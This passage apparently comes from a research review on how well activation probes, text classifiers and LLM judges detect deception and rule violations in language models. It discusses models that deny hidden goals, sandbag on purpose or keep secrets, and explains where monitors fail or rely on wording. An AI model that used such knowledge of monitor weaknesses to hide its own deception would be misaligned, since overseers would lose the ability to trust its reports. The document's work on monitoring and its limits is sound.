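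$$(r_1+s_1)+(r_2+s_2)=(r_1+s_2)+(r_2+s_1).$$

The two violations therefore can't both score higher than the two compliant cases. If the first rule adds 2 points, the retail scenario adds 1 and the others add nothing, the violations score 3 and 0 while the compliant cases score 2 and 1. One violation scores higher than both compliant cases and the other scores lower than both, so the AUC is 0.50. Any other weights also give an AUC of 0.50 within the set.

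Training can't find better weights, because the two violations together contain exactly the same words as the two compliant cases. The best choice is a weight of zero for every word, which gives all cases the same score. Sadhu and colleagues confirmed this by fitting TF-IDF classifiers to the rules, the scenarios and both together, all of which scored exactly 0.500.

| Detector | AUC | Sets with all four verdicts right |
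|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.500 | 0.0% |
| Probes fitted to the original compliance cases | 0.50–0.54 | 0.0–3.5% |
| Best probe refitted to crossed cases | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| LLM judge, immediate verdict | 0.507 | 0.0% |
| Same judge, reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4% |

Guessing each verdict by coin toss would get all four right in 6.25% of sets. Several detectors did worse because a detector that gives a scenario the same verdict under both rules cannot get all four right. This fits another finding from the audit, that deleting the rule from the original compliance cases left the probe's mean AUC at about 0.95.

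The refitted probes' scores depended on the size of the model. On Llama-3.2-1B they scored no more than 0.507, although probes on the same model had reached 0.887 on the simpler pairs. Most of that earlier success must have come from recognising strict rules. Probes reached 0.616 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.670 on Qwen3-8B. These scores are low, but they are better evidence than many higher ones, because a sum of word weights can't account for any of the improvement over 0.50.

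The benchmark also shows that the text can contain the answer even when the lexical floor is 0.50. The judge used only the text and did well once it could work through the comparison step by step. Sadhu and colleagues tested this on only 40 of the 200 sets, with one prompt and one run, and the judge used much more computation than when it answered immediately. The result doesn't show that step-by-step reasoning is the only way to solve these cases.

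Giving a detector the rule isn't enough either. LPG, a guard model designed to apply custom policies, scored 0.535. When Sadhu and colleagues replaced a violated rule with its permissive counterpart, LPG changed only 7.1% of its verdicts, even though it usually cited the right rule.

### Deception that the text does not state

A careful reader can work out every label in the crossed cases, but some lies can't be identified from the text alone. If a model says that it has no hidden goal, the statement may be true for one model and false for another. A detector that sees only the text can't distinguish the two, so a probe that could would be strong evidence that probes can detect more than wording.

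In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) separate "contextual" falsehoods, which contradict something earlier in the conversation, from "introspective" ones, whose label depends on what the model believes. They trained probes on about 153,000 contextually labelled transcripts, mostly of artificial conversations, then tested them on introspective falsehoods.

In one test, two fine-tuned models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one of them had it. With the models' reasoning removed, a probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUC of 0.995. A text classifier would have an AUC of 0.50 if the denials were identical. The transcripts had the same structure, but models that write their own denials may phrase them differently, so it would be useful to test whether a TF-IDF classifier can also separate them. Fine-tuning can also shift a model's activations,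 so the probe's scores might differ between the models for reasons unrelated to lying.

Another test avoids this second problem by comparing answers from the same model. The researchers asked each of eight models with hidden goals about a goal it had and about goals it lacked. The axial probe, a small transformer that reads many layers and tokens, had a median AUC of 0.908. However, the questions concerned different goals, so the topic could have affected the scores.

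The researchers also asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to admitting and denying a lie. This simple self-report did just as well, with a median AUC of 0.913. It requires access to token probabilities but no probe, so a team with that access might prefer it.

The probe did worst on a model trained to underperform at mathematics, with an AUC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not have believed it had this goal. When they added an example of the hidden behaviour to the conversation, the AUC rose to 0.93. This increase supports their explanation. But the example also put evidence of the lie into the text, which made the test much more like the probe's training data.

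They also tested the probes on political questions that models developed in China are known to answer falsely. All four kinds of probe had AUCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The wording was informative in this test, since a Claude judge had labelled the answers by reading them. The researchers kept only the answers that the judge rated clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which makes ranking easier. They argue that a monitor with the same censorship as the model would miss these falsehoods.

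Results from smaller training sets are much less encouraging. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested probes on a model that had learned a user's gender and been told to keep it secret. Six kinds of probe trained on other lies had AUCs of 0.29 to 0.61 when the model denied knowing the gender. A probe trained on half of the gender dataset and tested on the other half had an AUC of 1.00.

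The perfect score shows that the activations differ between lies and honest answers in that dataset, but not why, since the two groups of answers may also differ in wording. A TF-IDF classifier fitted to the same half would help show whether wording explains the score. In the matched-pair study, text classifiers also improved greatly when trained on data like the test set.

On another dataset, where a model denied knowing how to do something dangerous, the transferred probes scored 0.12 to 0.42. Moustafa and colleagues' probes therefore tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A score as low as 0.12 is far from chance, so a probe with that score was detecting something related to the label but ranking the answers in reverse.

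Some researchers try to keep a probe from relying on wording by controlling its training data. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, used the same factual statement as the response to two system prompts, one instructing the model to be honest and the other to deceive. They also left out the last five tokens of the response, so that the probe couldn't learn from whether the statement was true.

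A text classifier that used only the responses would score 0.50 on this training data. One that also used the prompts could score 1.00 by detecting the word "honest". The probe also has access to information from the prompts, because the model's activations reflect them. It may learn to detect the model's intention to deceive, as Natarajan and colleagues conclude, or it may partly learn how the model responds to particular words in the instructions.

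The choice of prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUC across 2,000 probes, while the layer and the training facts each accounted for less than 3%. The standard pair of prompts gave a mean AUC of 0.689 on ten deception datasets, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Picking the best prompts for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, but the researchers used the test results to pick them, so some of that gain is luck.

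### Averaging over different tokens

Even when every response has the same wording, a probe's score can depend on which tokens it averages. One researcher demonstrated this in an experiment posted on an online forum. The researcher trained probes on 287 role-playing responses and used them to rank 912 multiple-choice responses, some of which showed sandbagging, or deliberately poor performance. After scoring the multiple-choice responses, the researcher replaced each with a fixed sentence that gave only the chosen answer.

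| Tokens averaged | AUC, original response | AUC, fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same rewriting raised the AUC under one averaging rule and lowered it under the other. The two changes differ by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). A researcher who tried only one rule could have concluded, depending on the rule, that formatting was hiding the probe's ability or creating it.

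The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because the researcher fitted a separate probe for each rule. The fixed sentence also removed the reasoning on which the original labels depended, so it is doubtful that a sentence giving only an answer is deceptive just because the response it replaced was. The confirmed result comes from one small Llama model, and other models may behave differently.

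A simple baseline that used only the dataset each question came from also did far better than any of these probes. Its AUC was 0.946, because most deceptive responses came from some datasets and most honest ones from others. Replacing the responses left the questions unchanged, so the activations could still carry information about them. Holding the response constant is therefore not enough if the prompts predict the label.

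### The objection that matched sets are artificial

Real users don't send requests in matched pairs, and the topic of a request is often useful evidence. A detector that flags requests about malware may work well on a cookery website, where nobody has a legitimate reason to discuss malware. Testing the detector only on matched pairs would make it look almost useless.

Matched pairs can show which users a detector would fail, even though an AUC on them is not a reliable forecast of performance in use. Suppose a service receives 10,000 harmless requests, and Llama's probe blocks 98.6% of those that resemble the matched pairs and none of the rest. If 1% of the requests resemble the pairs, the probe blocks about 99. If 30% do, as might happen at a security company, it blocks about 2,960. A team deploying the probe would need to estimate that share from its own traffic, because Schwarz designed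 the pairs to expose failures, not to represent ordinary use.

The pairs may also be less closely matched than they appear. In a check Schwarz ran with GPT-5.6 Sol, the two requests were rated as having the same topic in 93% of pairs but the same form in only 72%. Rejecting and replacing unsuitable drafts can leave regular differences in style between the harmful and harmless requests. The text classifier's AUC of 0.955 shows that the text still contained plenty of clues to which requests were harmful. The labels seem sound, since GPT-5.6 Sol's judgements agreed with 94% of them, although no second person checked them.

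Crossed cases are even less natural, because every number has to fall between two limits. A detector that fails on them might still do well at a company with typical rules, but it would be unreliable at one with unusual rules, because it would flag whatever counts as a violation at most companies.

Researchers can also hold the prompt constant without writing artificial pairs. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards an answer the model did not believe. They sampled each prompt up to 16 times and kept the questions that produced both an honest and a deceptive reply. A classifier therefore can't predict from the prompt alone whether a reply is deceptive, though a monitor that sees the hint could still check whether the reply follows it.

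A team studying sycophancy could do the same with its users' prompts. It would sample several responses to each prompt, label them, and compare the probe with a text classifier only on pairs of responses to the same prompt. For some prompts, either all of the responses or none of them would be sycophantic, and the team would have to leave those prompts out.
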